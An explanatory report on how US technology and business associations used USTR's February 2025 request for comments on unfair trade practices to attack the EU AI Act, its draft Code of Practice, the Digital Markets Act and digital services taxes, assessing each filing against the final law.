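# Tech industry filings against the EU AI Act in the US Trade Representative's 2025 review of unfair trade practices

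## What USTR asked for in February 2025, and why tech groups were ready to answer

In February 2025 the Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR), which negotiates American trade agreements and investigates foreign trade practices, asked the public to identify foreign practices that were unfair to the United States. Technology and business associations responded with complaints about European digital law, including the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence. Their filings made the dispute over AI regulation a trade policy issue, and the US government can use tariffs to respond to a foreign law.

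### The orders behind the request

The request grew out of two presidential memoranda. President Trump signed the first, the White House's *America First Trade Policy* (2025), on 20 January, the day he took office. In section 2(c), he told the Trade Representative to identify other countries' unfair trade practices and recommend remedies. Under section 5(c), the results were due by 1 April in a single report, along with reviews of trade agreements and of China. Trump did not mention AI or European regulation in the memorandum.

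On 13 February, in the White House memorandum *Reciprocal Trade and Tariffs* (2025), President Trump ordered officials to work out "the equivalent of a reciprocal tariff" for each trading partner. They were to count the partner's tariffs, taxes, subsidies and any "burdensome regulatory requirements" on American businesses operating there. The memorandum also lists "digital trade barriers" as a kind of non-tariff barrier, meaning a measure other than a customs duty that makes it harder to sell into a market. But that definition covers only trade in goods, and an AI service sold over the internet is not obviously a good. The clause on burdensome regulation therefore gave a complaint about the AI Act a stronger basis than the definition did.

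### What the notice asked for

USTR announced its *Request for Comments To Assist in Reviewing and Identifying Unfair Trade Practices* (2025) on 20 February and published it in the Federal Register, the US government's official gazette, on 25 February. Comments were due two weeks later, on 11 March. The responses, collected in public docket USTR-2025-0001, would inform both the 1 April report and the investigations that Trump had ordered on 13 February.

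USTR defined unfair practices loosely. They could include "an expansive range" of policies, measures or barriers that harm American production or exports, and even a country's failure to act against "non-market" practices. USTR was more specific about evidence. It asked filers to name the country and the practice, explain briefly how the practice works, and describe its effect on them or on American interests. It also asked them to quantify the harm, ideally in dollars, and to explain how they calculated it.

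That last request was hard to meet, as USTR knew. A year earlier, it had explained in its annual survey of obstacles to American exports, the *2024 National Trade Estimate Report on Foreign Trade Barriers* (2024), that non-tariff measures are far harder to cost than tariffs because nobody has a ready estimate of the extra expense they impose. Two weeks left little time to produce one, and the short deadline favoured organisations that had already written down their complaints.

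USTR would consider complaints about any country, but it was particularly interested in large economies and those with which the United States has its biggest goods trade deficits. The 21 economies it listed, including China, Japan, the United Kingdom and the European Union, together account for 88 percent of American goods trade. Filers could address the EU as a whole or its member states individually. They could also mark business information as confidential, so the public docket may not show everything USTR received.

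For remedies, USTR repeated the list of legal powers in the January memorandum. The list includes a 1916 statute on unfair competition in imports, the safeguard rules that allow temporary protection against import surges, and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. It also includes section 338 of the Tariff Act of 1930, which allows extra duties on countries that discriminate against American commerce, and section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974.

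### How a Section 301 case works

Section 301 is the best fit for complaints about digital rules because the statute defines "commerce" to include services and investment. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974* (2026) sets out the procedure. Any interested person can petition USTR to open a case, and the agency must accept or reject the petition within 45 days. It can also open a case without a petition. After opening a case, USTR publishes a notice, takes public comment and asks the foreign government for consultations. If the consultations fail and a trade agreement governs the matter, USTR must request formal dispute settlement under that agreement. If no trade agreement applies, it has 12 months from the start of the investigation to decide the case.

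USTR must act if it finds a breach of a trade agreement, or an "unjustifiable" practice that burdens American commerce. If it finds the practice "unreasonable or discriminatory", it can choose whether to act. It can impose tariffs or other import restrictions, suspend trade concessions, or make a binding agreement that commits the foreign government to end the practice or compensate the United States. The action lapses after four years unless somebody asks for it to continue and USTR reviews the case.

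A company that finds the AI Act too burdensome would usually argue that the law is unreasonable or discriminatory, so even a successful case would leave the response up to USTR. A comment in the docket was also not a petition, so it did not start the 45-day clock or require USTR to open an investigation.

### The memorandum on "overseas extortion"

On 21 February, the day after USTR announced the docket, Trump signed a third memorandum, which people have confused with the docket ever since. The White House's *Defending American Companies and Innovators From Overseas Extortion and Unfair Fines* (2025) specifically addresses digital taxes and regulation. Trump promised tariffs and other responses if a foreign government imposed fines, taxes or other burdens that were discriminatory, disproportionate, or designed to transfer money or intellectual property from American companies. He told USTR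 to decide whether to reopen Section 301 investigations into the digital services taxes of France, Austria, Italy, Spain, Turkey and the United Kingdom. He also ordered a review of whether EU or British rules push American companies to moderate content in ways that undermine free speech.

The memorandum does not name any EU law. The accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Issues Directive to Prevent the Unfair Exploitation* (2025), names two for scrutiny: the Digital Markets Act, which governs the conduct of very large platforms, and the Digital Services Act, which governs how online services handle content. Neither document mentions the AI Act.

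The docket was based on the memoranda of 20 January and 13 February and covered every sector. The 21 February memorandum called for its own reviews and a separate channel for businesses to report harmful foreign taxes and rules. In the National Law Review's *President Trump Takes Additional Actions on Reciprocal Tariffs* (2025), the law firm K&L Gates treated the docket and these reviews as parallel proceedings. But Trump wanted the reviews' findings on digital regulation in the 1 April report that the docket was also informing, so it is hard to trace any later government complaint about a digital law to a particular filing.

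### The laws and taxes in dispute

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which lobbies for computer, internet and telecoms companies, summarised the AI Act for USTR in its *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024). The Act sorts AI systems by risk and bans some uses outright. High-risk systems must pass a conformity assessment, which checks that they meet the law's requirements, and their makers must keep monitoring them once they are on the market. Lower-risk systems are subject to transparency duties. Separate rules apply to general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and be built into many products, and the rules are stricter for models that pose "systemic risk". The Act also applies to companies outside Europe if people in the EU use their systems' output. Fines for banned uses go up to 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover.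 For makers of general-purpose models, the maximum is 3 percent or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Under the schedule as of March 2025, these duties took effect in stages. The bans had applied since 2 February, the general-purpose model rules would follow on 2 August 2025, and most of the high-risk rules would follow on 2 August 2026. AI inside certain products already covered by EU safety law had a further year. When the docket closed, no company yet had to comply with the parts of the Act that the industry disliked most, so any figure for the cost of complying with them was a forecast.

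The Code of Practice is a voluntary document that describes how makers of general-purpose models can meet their duties under the Act. It was still a draft in March 2025, so an association with no hope of getting the Act repealed might at least get the Code changed. CCIA had already told USTR in October 2024 that several areas of the Code needed attention.

Under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the European Commission designates very large platforms as "gatekeepers", which must share certain data with other businesses, offer users a choice of rival products such as browsers, and stop favouring their own services. By April 2024 the Commission had designated six companies, as CCIA's Amir Nasr pointed out in *Why a USTR Report Represents Another Step Back for Digital Trade* (2024). Five were American and the sixth was Chinese. The thresholds are based on size, not nationality, and much of the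 trade argument is about whether a neutral rule that applies mostly to American firms is discriminatory.

Individual countries, not the EU, levy digital services taxes (DSTs). These taxes apply to large companies' revenue from certain digital services in a country, so a company can owe the tax even in a year when it makes no profit. According to the Congressional Research Service, the first Trump administration investigated DSTs in 11 jurisdictions under Section 301 and found some of them discriminatory, but immediately suspended its tariffs to allow time for negotiation. In October 2021, Austria, France, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom agreed to credit part of what companies paid in DSTs against a future international tax, and the United States dropped its trade actions against them. The international tax framework then stalled, and the United States withdrew from it in 2025.

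### The quarrel over the 2024 trade barriers report

Tech associations came to the docket with a grievance against USTR itself, which had sharply cut its list of foreign trade barriers in March 2024, under President Biden. USTR must send this list, the National Trade Estimate (NTE), to Congress every year. A listing signals to the foreign country that Washington has noticed the barrier, but doesn't commit the US government to anything. The 2024 report's section on EU digital barriers covers only digital services taxes and a proposal to make large internet companies pay telecoms operators for network use. Nasr found that the report no longer mentioned the DMA at all, and that its mentions of the AI Act had shrunk to narrow points about trade secrets.

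Katherine Tai, then the Trade Representative, defended the cuts in the press release that USTR (2024) issued with the report. She argued that every government has a sovereign right to regulate in the public interest, and that the NTE had grown to include measures without regard to whether they were legitimate uses of that right. Her examples, none of them a digital law, were South African policies to make the economy fairer after apartheid, import licences for narcotics and explosives, and limits on trade in endangered species.

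Two weeks later, fifteen associations, including CCIA and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, took the matter to Congress. Their paper, *USTR's Flawed Approach to Digital Trade in the 2024 National Trade Estimate* (National Foreign Trade Council, 2024), counted at least 80 digital measures that USTR no longer raised as concerns. USTR had also cut the number of countries where it analysed data localisation rules, which require companies to keep data inside a country, from 24 to seven. The associations called this both unwise and unlawful. The Trade Act requires USTR to "identify and analyze" significant barriers, and the factors it must weigh do not include whether a foreign government's purpose is legitimate. The Act also requires USTR to explain why it has taken no action against a listed barrier, which would be pointless if the list included only barriers it meant to act against.

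This is a fairly persuasive reading of the statute, but the duty covers only "significant" barriers, and someone has to judge which barriers are significant. At one point the associations drop the word and write as if USTR had to list every barrier.

Supporters of the shorter list cared more about the policy. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, noted that the number of countries with digital barriers had dropped from 37 to 22, and reported that consumer and digital rights groups had responded more warmly than business. In the American Economic Liberties Project's *USTR's 2024 Trade Barrier Report Makes U.S. Trade Policy More Consistent*, Lori Wallach argued that USTR had used earlier reports to attack foreign privacy and competition policies of the kind Congress or the Biden administration was trying to enact at home. The associations replied that trade agreements already contain exceptions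 for such laws and have never stopped Congress from passing one.

The 2025 notice gave these groups a second chance. A new administration was asking for an "expansive range" of complaints, with no test of whether a foreign law served a legitimate purpose. Their complaints still fit the review imperfectly, because Trump had ordered it largely to shrink a deficit in goods, while the associations themselves put the American surplus in digitally enabled services at $256 billion for 2022.

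### Complaints already on file

Objections to the AI Act had by then been circulating in Washington for more than two years. In October 2022, while the Act was still a draft, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Artificial Intelligence Export Competitiveness* (2022) answered a Commerce Department request about foreign AI rules that might affect exports. That month the U.S. government also sent the Europeans an informal diplomatic paper, *U.S. Non-Paper regarding the September 2022 Revisions* (2022), which praised the draft's "thoughtful architecture" before turning to its concerns. In March 2023 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) told the heads of the EU-US Trade and Technology Council, a forum for settling such differences, in a letter that the EU's approach could hurt Europe's own competitiveness. CCIA's *Digital trade barriers in the European Union* (2024), a list of 42 EU barriers drawn from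 the group's annual NTE comments, included the AI Act.

The fullest of these early complaints is CCIA's October 2024 filing, which asked USTR to raise the Act in that council. CCIA objected that the definition of "high-risk" was too broad, that the bans were vague enough to cover harmless products, and that the Act didn't make clear how responsibilities were divided between a system's developer and the business using it. It added that some high-risk duties might be technically impossible to meet with certainty. It also said the vague bans were why many AI applications that had launched elsewhere were not available in Europe, but gave no examples.

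Its requests were mild. It proposed flexible enforcement and mutual recognition, under which the EU would accept safety checks done in the United States and vice versa. It said outright that USTR need not seek the reversal of the DMA. Five months later, CCIA (2025) announced that it had filed in the new docket on deadline day, this time in a process whose stated purpose was to find remedies for unfair trade.

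The trade publication Electron Libre counted 768 responses to USTR's request, from industries including fishing and carmaking. According to its article *What American companies do not like about European regulations*, Canada, Brazil and Japan sent comments, but no European government or EU institution did. The article misdates the request and links it to the 21 February memorandum, so its count should be treated with some caution. The Federal Register's page for the request shows only 62 comments, a figure it takes from the government-wide site Regulations.gov. The most likely reason for the gap is that USTR had told people to file through its own portal instead.

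## What the filings said about the AI Act

The AI Act took up only a small part of the main tech filings, and some of their arguments against it were out of date. The Consumer Technology Association (2025), or CTA, which represents more than 1,200 electronics makers, developers and retailers, gave the longest list of objections. Most of them fit the draft that the European Commission proposed in 2021 better than the law the EU passed in 2024. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, made a more current and partly correct complaint about the draft Code of Practice in *Chamber Comments on Foreign Trade Barriers USTR* (2025).

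### A short entry in long lists

CTA's filing of about 30 pages covers the AI Act in three paragraphs on page 23. The Act is one of ten EU measures on CTA's lists. It gets about as much space as the DMA and less than the EU's rules on foreign subsidies.

The Chamber gave the AI Act even less space. Its country-by-country annex covers eight EU issues, from drug patents to methane and deforestation, none of which concerns AI. The Act appears only in a second annex, on digital practices. It gets three sentences there under cloud and cybersecurity policy and one mention in a passage on fines.

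USTR had asked for estimates of harm in dollars, but neither the Chamber nor CTA gave one for the AI Act. The Chamber did give figures for other laws, saying that the EU's medical device rules cost more than $1 billion and that restrictions on a family of industrial chemicals put 502,000 American jobs at risk. CTA advised USTR to use existing economic analyses to work out what foreign barriers cost.

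### CTA's four objections

CTA complained first that the Act defines AI so broadly that it covers "common software". That was a fair criticism of the 2021 proposal, which included software built with statistical, search and optimisation methods. Under Article 3 of the final Act, an AI system must infer from its inputs how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The preamble excludes systems that only follow rules written by people, and the Commission's guidelines of February 2025 give ordinary spreadsheets and database tools as examples of excluded software. The definition is still wide enough to include a spam filter that learns from examples. But its breadth matters less than CTA implied, because most of a company's duties under the Act depend on what its system is for.

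CTA had a better point when it said there was "significant uncertainty" over how to assess risk. Article 6 treats a system as high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that must already pass an outside inspection under EU safety law. It also covers uses listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants, marking exams and judging whether someone should get a loan. Those categories are fairly clear, but the Act creates doubt by making an exception for listed systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they only do a narrow procedural task. The company decides for itself whether its system qualifies, and must document its reasons. The Act gave the Commission until February 2026 to publish guidelines with examples, so in March 2025 a company with a borderline product had to guess.

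The complaint about the duties for high-risk systems relies on wording the EU had already changed. CTA called the requirements "technically unfeasible" and gave "error-free datasets" as its example. Article 10 of the 2021 proposal required training data to be "free of errors and complete", which no large dataset is. The final Article 10 requires this only "to the best extent possible" and defines completeness in relation to the system's intended purpose.

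CTA also found it unclear how the Act divides responsibility between developers and the businesses that use their systems. The final Act defines both roles and gives each its own duties. Under Article 25, a business takes on the developer's duties if, for instance, it substantially modifies a high-risk system. Responsibility is still hard to assign in some cases, particularly when a business builds a high-risk product on somebody else's general-purpose model. The technical standards that would turn the duties into practical steps were also unfinished. CTA mentioned that standards were coming but didn't cite the delay as a problem, though that would have been a stronger argument than the one about datasets.

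CTA's objection to the banned uses was out of date. CTA wrote that the scope of the bans "varies widely" between the Commission's proposal and the positions of the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, but the three institutions had settled the list in December 2023. Article 5 bans eight practices, including social scoring, scraping facial images from the internet to build recognition databases, and inferring people's emotions at work or school. Those bans had been in force for five weeks when CTA filed. CCIA had complained in October 2024 that the bans were vague, an objection that could apply to the final list.

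### A passage from 2023

CTA's filing contradicts itself about whether the EU has adopted the Act. It begins by saying the EU adopted the Act in August 2024, but ends by calling it a "proposed regulation" whose adoption "may happen as early as November". The August date is slightly wrong, because Parliament and the Council had both approved the Act by May 2024 and it entered into force in August. CTA also gives August 2026 as the date the Act takes effect, although the Act's bans already applied.

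The passage's ending fits only the months between June 2023, when Parliament took its position, and the deal that December. CTA most likely wrote the passage then and later added a new opening. It would have had older text to draw on because it regularly files comments of this kind, including some the previous October for USTR's annual trade barriers report (Consumer Technology Association, 2024).

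Two of CTA's other AI entries were also out of date. CTA described Canada's AI bill, which it called "loosely modeled" on the EU Act, as still before a parliamentary committee, but the bill had died in January 2025 when the government suspended Parliament. It called South Korea's AI law "pending" although the National Assembly had passed it in December 2024. These entries and one on a Brazilian bill do support CTA's point that other countries might copy the EU Act. American developers could comply more easily with one set of European rules than with a dozen variations on them.

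CTA also wrote, without offering evidence, that proposals to class general-purpose and generative AI as high-risk were influenced by a "digital sovereignty" agenda aimed at reducing dependence on American and Chinese technology. The final Act does not class general-purpose models as high-risk, and it applies to European companies as well as foreign ones. Some of the history is also evidence against CTA's claim. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy argued for lighter rules on these models, in part to protect European developers. A government that wanted to build up its own AI industry had good reason to oppose strict rules, because its own companies would have to follow them.

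### The Chamber and the draft Code of Practice

The Chamber claimed, without citing a provision, that the draft Code would impose "more aggressive restrictions" on American AI models than on European and Chinese ones. It was probably referring to the second draft, from December 2024, because the EU published the third on 11 March, the day the docket closed. Since signing the Code is voluntary, developers can show in other ways that they comply with the Act, so any unequal treatment would have to come mainly from the law itself.

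The Act's stricter rules for models with "systemic risk" require developers to test them for serious dangers, including by trying to provoke bad behaviour, and to reduce the risks they find. The law presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Meyer (2025), in *Don’t water down Europe’s AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn*, judged that this threshold probably covered many of the most powerful models of the time.

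That test applies to developers of any nationality, but in early 2025 the models above the threshold were mostly American. Few companies publish their figures, but Meta reported that its largest Llama 3.1 model took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, nearly four times the threshold. Mistral Large 2, from a French company, probably exceeded it too, so at least one European developer could expect the same duties.

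The comparison with China is more favourable to the Chamber. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reported training its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model uses 37 billion of its parameters, the numbers it learns in training, to process each token. A common rule of thumb is six operations per active parameter per token:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

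That is about a third of the threshold. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3 that competed with OpenAI's best public reasoning model. On these numbers, R1 would not be presumed to pose systemic risk. Because DeepSeek released R1 under an open licence, the company would also be exempt from preparing technical documentation for regulators and customers.

The Chamber had a decent argument that it didn't make. The Act could have treated a leading Chinese model more lightly than American models of similar ability. But this would have been a side effect of measuring risk by computing power, and the Act provides ways to correct it. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and the developer of a model above the threshold can argue that it poses none. It is hard to call that discrimination against American companies, although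 the rule did affect mostly them.

The Chamber also warned that the Code would "compel disclosure of U.S. trade secrets" to foreign authorities and competitors. The claim about authorities is true in a limited sense. Developers must give technical documentation on request to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement unit for these models, and that documentation may contain trade secrets. Article 78 requires officials to keep those secrets confidential.

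The worry about competitors has some basis too. A developer must give businesses that build on its model information including the model's architecture and number of parameters, which several American labs don't publish. Some of those businesses could also be rivals. The Act says this duty must respect trade secrets, but in March 2025 nobody knew how much the AI Office would let developers withhold. It was reasonable to press the EU on this while the Code was still a draft.

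The Act already did much of what the Chamber asked of the EU. The Chamber wanted the EU to avoid classing general-purpose AI as high-risk. The Act avoids this, although a product built on such a model can be high-risk if its use is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The Chamber also wanted a definition of AI in line with that of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, and the final Act's definition is nearly identical. It pointed to the G7's 2023 Hiroshima principles as an example to follow. Those are voluntary, but they ask developers of advanced AI to identify and reduce risks before and after release, much as the Act does for models with systemic risk.

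The Chamber grouped the AI Act with the DMA and the Digital Services Act as laws that give the EU "broad powers to fine U.S. companies", and said that enforcement falls overwhelmingly on American firms. Its evidence came from competition and data protection cases. There were no AI Act fines to cite, since the Act's first penalty rules would apply only in August 2025, and those for general-purpose models a year later. National authorities would handle most fines, and the Commission would handle those for general-purpose models.

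### What the other associations wrote

The National Foreign Trade Council (2025), which represents American companies that trade and invest abroad, did not name the AI Act in its 11-page filing. It wrote, without elaborating, that the Biden administration's shorter list of trade barriers had encouraged "many elements" of the EU's digital sovereignty agenda. Its examples of burdensome European rules were about supply chains, deforestation and product safety.

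The council's complaint that American companies were increasingly shut out of standards-setting, particularly in Europe, could still apply to AI. European standards bodies are writing the technical standards for high-risk AI, and a company that follows the approved ones is legally presumed to meet the corresponding duties. Whoever writes those standards therefore has real influence over what the Act requires. The council didn't connect its complaint to the Act.

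CCIA's announcement of its own filing did not mention the AI Act. It discussed EU digital regulation as a whole and gave cost estimates for all of it together. CCIA had sent USTR its detailed objections to the Act five months earlier.

BSA, which lobbies for business software companies, wrote to USTR on 21 March, ten days after the deadline. According to its summary of the letter (BSA, 2025), it asked the agency to prioritize digital barriers that are discriminatory and significantly harm American innovation. The summary doesn't mention AI.

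Nine associations, including CCIA, CTA and the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), had already signed the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Multi Association Letter on IRA and EU Issues* (2023), which listed provisions of the draft AI Act among "additional discriminatory measures". The Chamber gave the Act little space in its own filing, but it showed its interest in May 2025 by sending a senior vice president, Sean Heather, to testify at a congressional hearing on the subject.

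### The letter to President Trump

Outside the docket, the associations made a broader case against foreign AI rules. On 12 March, the day after comments closed, 14 of them wrote to President Trump about his planned AI Action Plan. The National Foreign Trade Council (2025) posted the letter, whose signatories include CCIA, CTA, the Chamber and the tech groups ACT, TechNet and the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA). The National Association of Manufacturers also signed, but ITI did not.

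They asked Trump to use "available diplomatic and economic tools" to deter foreign governments from adopting AI rules that threaten American leadership. They also wanted future trade agreements to cover AI, and they wanted protection from governments that force companies to hand over source code or model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. They complained that some foreign governments were trying to stop American companies from investing in other American AI developers.

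The associations criticized the EU directly in one sentence of their letter and never named the AI Act. They called Europe's AI rules "highly prescriptive and overarching" and feared that other countries would use them as a template. They also mentioned Brazil and China, but readers in Brussels took the letter as an attack on European law. Stieffatre reported on it for the news service Agence Europe in *Digital and tech industry urges Donald Trump to oppose European AI regulations*, and noted that the administration had already threatened tariffs over the EU's digital rules.

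The phrase "economic tools" could include tariffs, though the associations' letter didn't use that word, and it didn't ask the president to avoid them. The associations probably meant something milder, since CTA, the Chamber and the National Foreign Trade Council were urging USTR that same week to negotiate and to avoid broad tariffs.

The signatories also asked the US government to keep working with American companies on voluntary evaluations of highly capable models, so that foreign regulators would accept those evaluations. They therefore accepted some testing of frontier models, but opposed a foreign government making it compulsory on its own terms.

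### European lawmakers object to the weaker draft

On 25 March, a group of current and former EU lawmakers who had helped negotiate the Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology, to object to the third draft of the Code, which they thought conceded too much. They were not directly answering the 12 March letter. Meyer traced how the drafts had changed. The first required developers to treat large-scale disinformation and discrimination as systemic risks. The second dropped explicit mention of disinformation but kept discrimination and large-scale manipulation that threatens democratic values, such as election interference. The third moved risks to democracy and fundamental rights to a list that developers could choose to consider.

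The lawmakers called it "dangerous, undemocratic" to use a Code to narrow what Parliament and the member states had agreed in law. The Act's text gives them a good argument, because it defines systemic risk to include negative effects on fundamental rights and on society as a whole. A voluntary Code can explain the duty to address these risks but shouldn't be able to remove part of it. The lawmakers also worried that developers with extreme political positions could use the gap left by a narrower Code to distort European elections.

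Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, thought American pressure had contributed to the change. He told Meyer it would be "very naive" to expect concessions to satisfy the Trump administration, because "it would never be enough". But after meeting the AI Office's experts that week, he was hopeful that they would restore the stronger wording. Marietje Schaake, a former EU lawmaker who was helping to draft the Code, welcomed the group's suggestions. The Commission withheld its position until the final draft.

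Pressure from Washington may well have affected the third draft. Vice President JD Vance had attacked European tech regulation in Paris in February, and American AI companies had stepped up their lobbying against parts of the Act. The comments in the docket are a much less likely cause, because the draft came out on the day they were due.

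## What the filings said about the Digital Markets Act, digital taxes and tariffs

The tech associations had a stronger case against the DMA than against the AI Act. The DMA's obligations had applied to gatekeepers since March 2024, and nearly all of these companies were American. Most of the companies that paid digital services taxes were American too.

### Counting the gatekeepers

The Consumer Technology Association (CTA) told USTR that there were six gatekeepers, five American and one Chinese, but that count was out of date. The European Commission had added Booking in May 2024, ten months before CTA filed, for its hotel reservation site, Booking.com (European Commission, *Commission designates Booking as a gatekeeper and opens a market investigation*, 2024). CTA probably reused old text here too, because it correctly gives the number as seven in its entry on a Brazilian bill nine pages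 earlier.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wrote that the DMA applies to "zero European firms". Whether that's right depends on how one classifies Booking. Booking.com was founded in the Netherlands and is still based there, but its parent, Booking Holdings, is American. According to Fortune's *Booking.com’s parent company is officially a gatekeeper, EU monopoly watchdog says* (2024), the Commission classed the parent as a gatekeeper. In a September 2025 statement to the House Judiciary Committee, CCIA (2025) counted five American gatekeepers and a sixth owned by an American company.

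The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's claim is therefore defensible, and an up-to-date count would have helped CTA's case slightly. The Chamber later softened its wording, saying in *Comments on Foreign Antitrust and Digital Trade* (December 2025) that the DMA catches American companies "almost exclusively".

### Whether a neutral threshold can discriminate

The Commission did not comment in the docket, but it had responded to accusations of discrimination five days before comments closed. Two Republican congressmen, Jim Jordan and Scott Fitzgerald, had written to the Commission in February that the DMA might target American companies and that EU fines amounted to taxes. *Commission defends EU digital markets rules in the face of US attacks* (Corlin, 2025) reported the reply from Commission vice-presidents Teresa Ribera and Henna Virkkunen. They wrote that the DMA's thresholds are quantitative and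 leave no room to discriminate by where a company has its headquarters. As evidence, they cited one gatekeeper with its headquarters in the EU and another in China. The EU example holds only if Booking counts as European. According to Foo's report for Reuters, they also noted that American enforcers had pursued the same companies in recent years.

According to Silicon Republic's *EU says Booking.com is a gatekeeper under DMA rules* (2024), a company meets the DMA's size test if it has had annual turnover of at least €7.5 billion in Europe for three years, or has a market value of at least €75 billion, and operates in at least three member states. It must also run a service listed in the DMA, such as a search engine, app store or social network, with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users a year in the EU. A company that meets these tests can still argue that it isn't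 a gatekeeper, so the DMA does not automatically cover every large American platform. The Commission declined to designate the advertising services of X and TikTok on the day it designated Booking, and that October it decided not to designate X's social network either.

CCIA's best evidence was about lawmakers' intent. It told the committee that in 2021 Andreas Schwab, the lawmaker steering the DMA through the European Parliament, had said the law should focus on the five largest American tech companies. Dita Charanzová, a vice-president of the Parliament, had written that the DMA and Digital Services Act proposals "target US companies". Schwab's reason was that these five were the "biggest problems" for competition in the EU, which would be a reason to regulate them wherever they came from, though lawmakers can choose neutral criteria while knowing which companies they will cover.

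The Commission would find it harder to answer a complaint about the DMA's list of services. The list has no category for music streaming, for instance, where Europe has a world leader in Spotify. CTA made this kind of argument about a Korean proposal, which it said relied on "hand-crafted sectoral definitions", but not about the DMA, which it criticized for imposing "one-size-fits-all" duties on companies with different business models. CTA also warned that a review due by May 2026 could extend the DMA to generative AI and cloud computing.

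CTA pointed out that gatekeeper status has consequences under other laws. The EU's Data Act gives people the right to transfer data from their connected products to other companies, but not to gatekeepers. EU lawmakers were also considering whether to exclude gatekeepers from a planned system for sharing financial data. Both measures help gatekeepers' rivals. CCIA argued that foreign rivals gain an unfair advantage when only designated companies have to follow the rules.

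Many of those rivals are American, however. On 5 March, Schwab and other members of the European Parliament wrote to the US attorney general and commerce secretary that many American companies wanted the DMA enforced. According to Corlin, they cited Epic Games, which was launching an app store to compete with Apple's and Google's. They expected Netflix and Disney to benefit from lower app store fees, and DuckDuckGo in search. They also named two gatekeepers as beneficiaries: Meta, which wanted its products to work with Apple's, and Google, in cloud computing. Y Combinator, an American investor in start-ups, also urged the White House that month to support the DMA. Much of the law's benefit may therefore go to American companies, although they still bear most of its burden.

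The associations also worried that other countries would copy the Digital Markets Act. The Chamber named South Korea, India, Australia, Brazil, Turkey and Japan as countries that had adopted or were considering similar platform rules. CTA feared that South Korea's rules would cover American platforms but not Chinese ones such as Temu, which had been winning customers there with low prices.

CCIA's filing also covered other countries' laws. In Australia, Information Age's *Big tech wants Trump's help to weaken Australian laws* and Lee (2025), in *US tech giants challenge Australian media rules*, reported CCIA's objections to rules that make platforms help pay for journalism.

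### How a digital services tax works

CTA, the Chamber and the National Foreign Trade Council attacked Canada's digital services tax, which Canada later withdrew. The tax was 3 percent of revenue from online marketplaces, targeted advertising, social media and user data. It applied to companies with worldwide revenue of at least €750 million and Canadian digital revenue of more than C$20 million. Canada enacted it in June 2024 but backdated it to January 2022, so the first payment, due on 30 June 2025, was to cover three years.

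Suppose a company earned C$220 million a year from these services in Canada. The first C$20 million was exempt, so it would owe:

3% × (C$220 million − C$20 million) = C$6 million a year

The company's first bill would be C$18 million. The tax would take about 9 percent of the company's Canadian profit if its profit margin there were 30 percent, and more than half if the margin were 5 percent.

The Chamber said Turkey's 7.5 percent digital tax threatened the survival of low-margin businesses, such as travel booking sites, in the Turkish market. It estimated that the tax cost American companies $100 million to $160 million a year. According to CTA, Turkey's president can set the rate anywhere from 1 to 15 percent.

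The associations also called digital taxes discriminatory. CTA's strongest evidence came from Spain, where 64 percent of the companies affected were American and 5.1 percent were Spanish. A €750 million threshold excludes most local companies without mentioning nationality, much as the DMA's thresholds do. The associations argued that Canada's tax also broke the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada. The National Foreign Trade Council complained that the Biden administration had requested formal consultations in August 2024 but taken no further action after they ended in November.

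Governments have a reasonable case for taxing these companies. CTA explained in its entry on Colombia that, under the usual international rules, a country can tax a business that has a physical presence or carries out its income-earning activity there. Governments with DSTs argue that these rules don't suit companies that can earn large sums from a country's users while employing hardly anyone there. They also argue that users help create the value by posting, writing reviews and supplying data. The UK tax applies specifically to search engines, social media and marketplaces that derive value from British users.

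That argument supports giving those countries a share of the tax, but it doesn't justify taxing revenue instead of profit. Revenue is easier to measure, and taxing it is less likely to conflict with treaties that limit taxes on foreign companies' profits. European governments generally presented their DSTs as temporary measures until countries could agree on new international rules. But those talks had stalled, and the 2021 deal on crediting DST payments covered only amounts accrued up to June 2024.

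### CTA's fourteen taxes

CTA's annex on DSTs covers 14 jurisdictions, but only seven had an ordinary DST in force: Austria, Canada, France, Italy, Spain, Turkey and the United Kingdom. Belgium and the Czech Republic had only proposals. Colombia and Kenya tax foreign companies that have a "significant economic presence", and Colombia's tax covers sales of physical goods as well as digital services.

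The other three are general consumption taxes. CTA's first entry is Australia's 10 percent goods and services tax, which Australia extended in 2017 to digital services that foreign companies sell to its consumers. Australian sellers already charged the tax, so the change treated foreign companies the same way. Indonesia's 11 percent tax and the Philippines' 12 percent tax are both value-added taxes (VATs). CTA called the Philippine tax a DST, but wrote in its entry that the tax applies to local and foreign suppliers alike.

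The Chamber and the National Foreign Trade Council rejected complaints about consumption taxes in the same docket. The Chamber explained that a German car buyer pays 19 percent VAT wherever the car was made, just as a buyer in Tennessee pays the state's 7 percent sales tax. It told USTR that such taxes are not a trade barrier and that responding with tariffs would be harmful. The National Foreign Trade Council agreed that VATs are not discriminatory, though it thought world trade rules treat them more favourably than American income taxes. Including consumption taxes weakened CTA's argument that foreign governments were singling out American companies.

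### What the European rules cost

CCIA's filing to USTR included a factsheet on the cost of EU digital regulation, which CCIA summarised in *EU Digital Regulations are Costing U.S. Tech Firms Billions Annually* (2025). CCIA put compliance costs at $430 million a year for a large American company, or $2.2 billion for the five largest. It separately estimated each company's "potential financial exposure" to litigation, fines and penalties at $4.3 billion to $12.5 billion a year, which comes to $21.5 billion to $62.5 billion for five companies.

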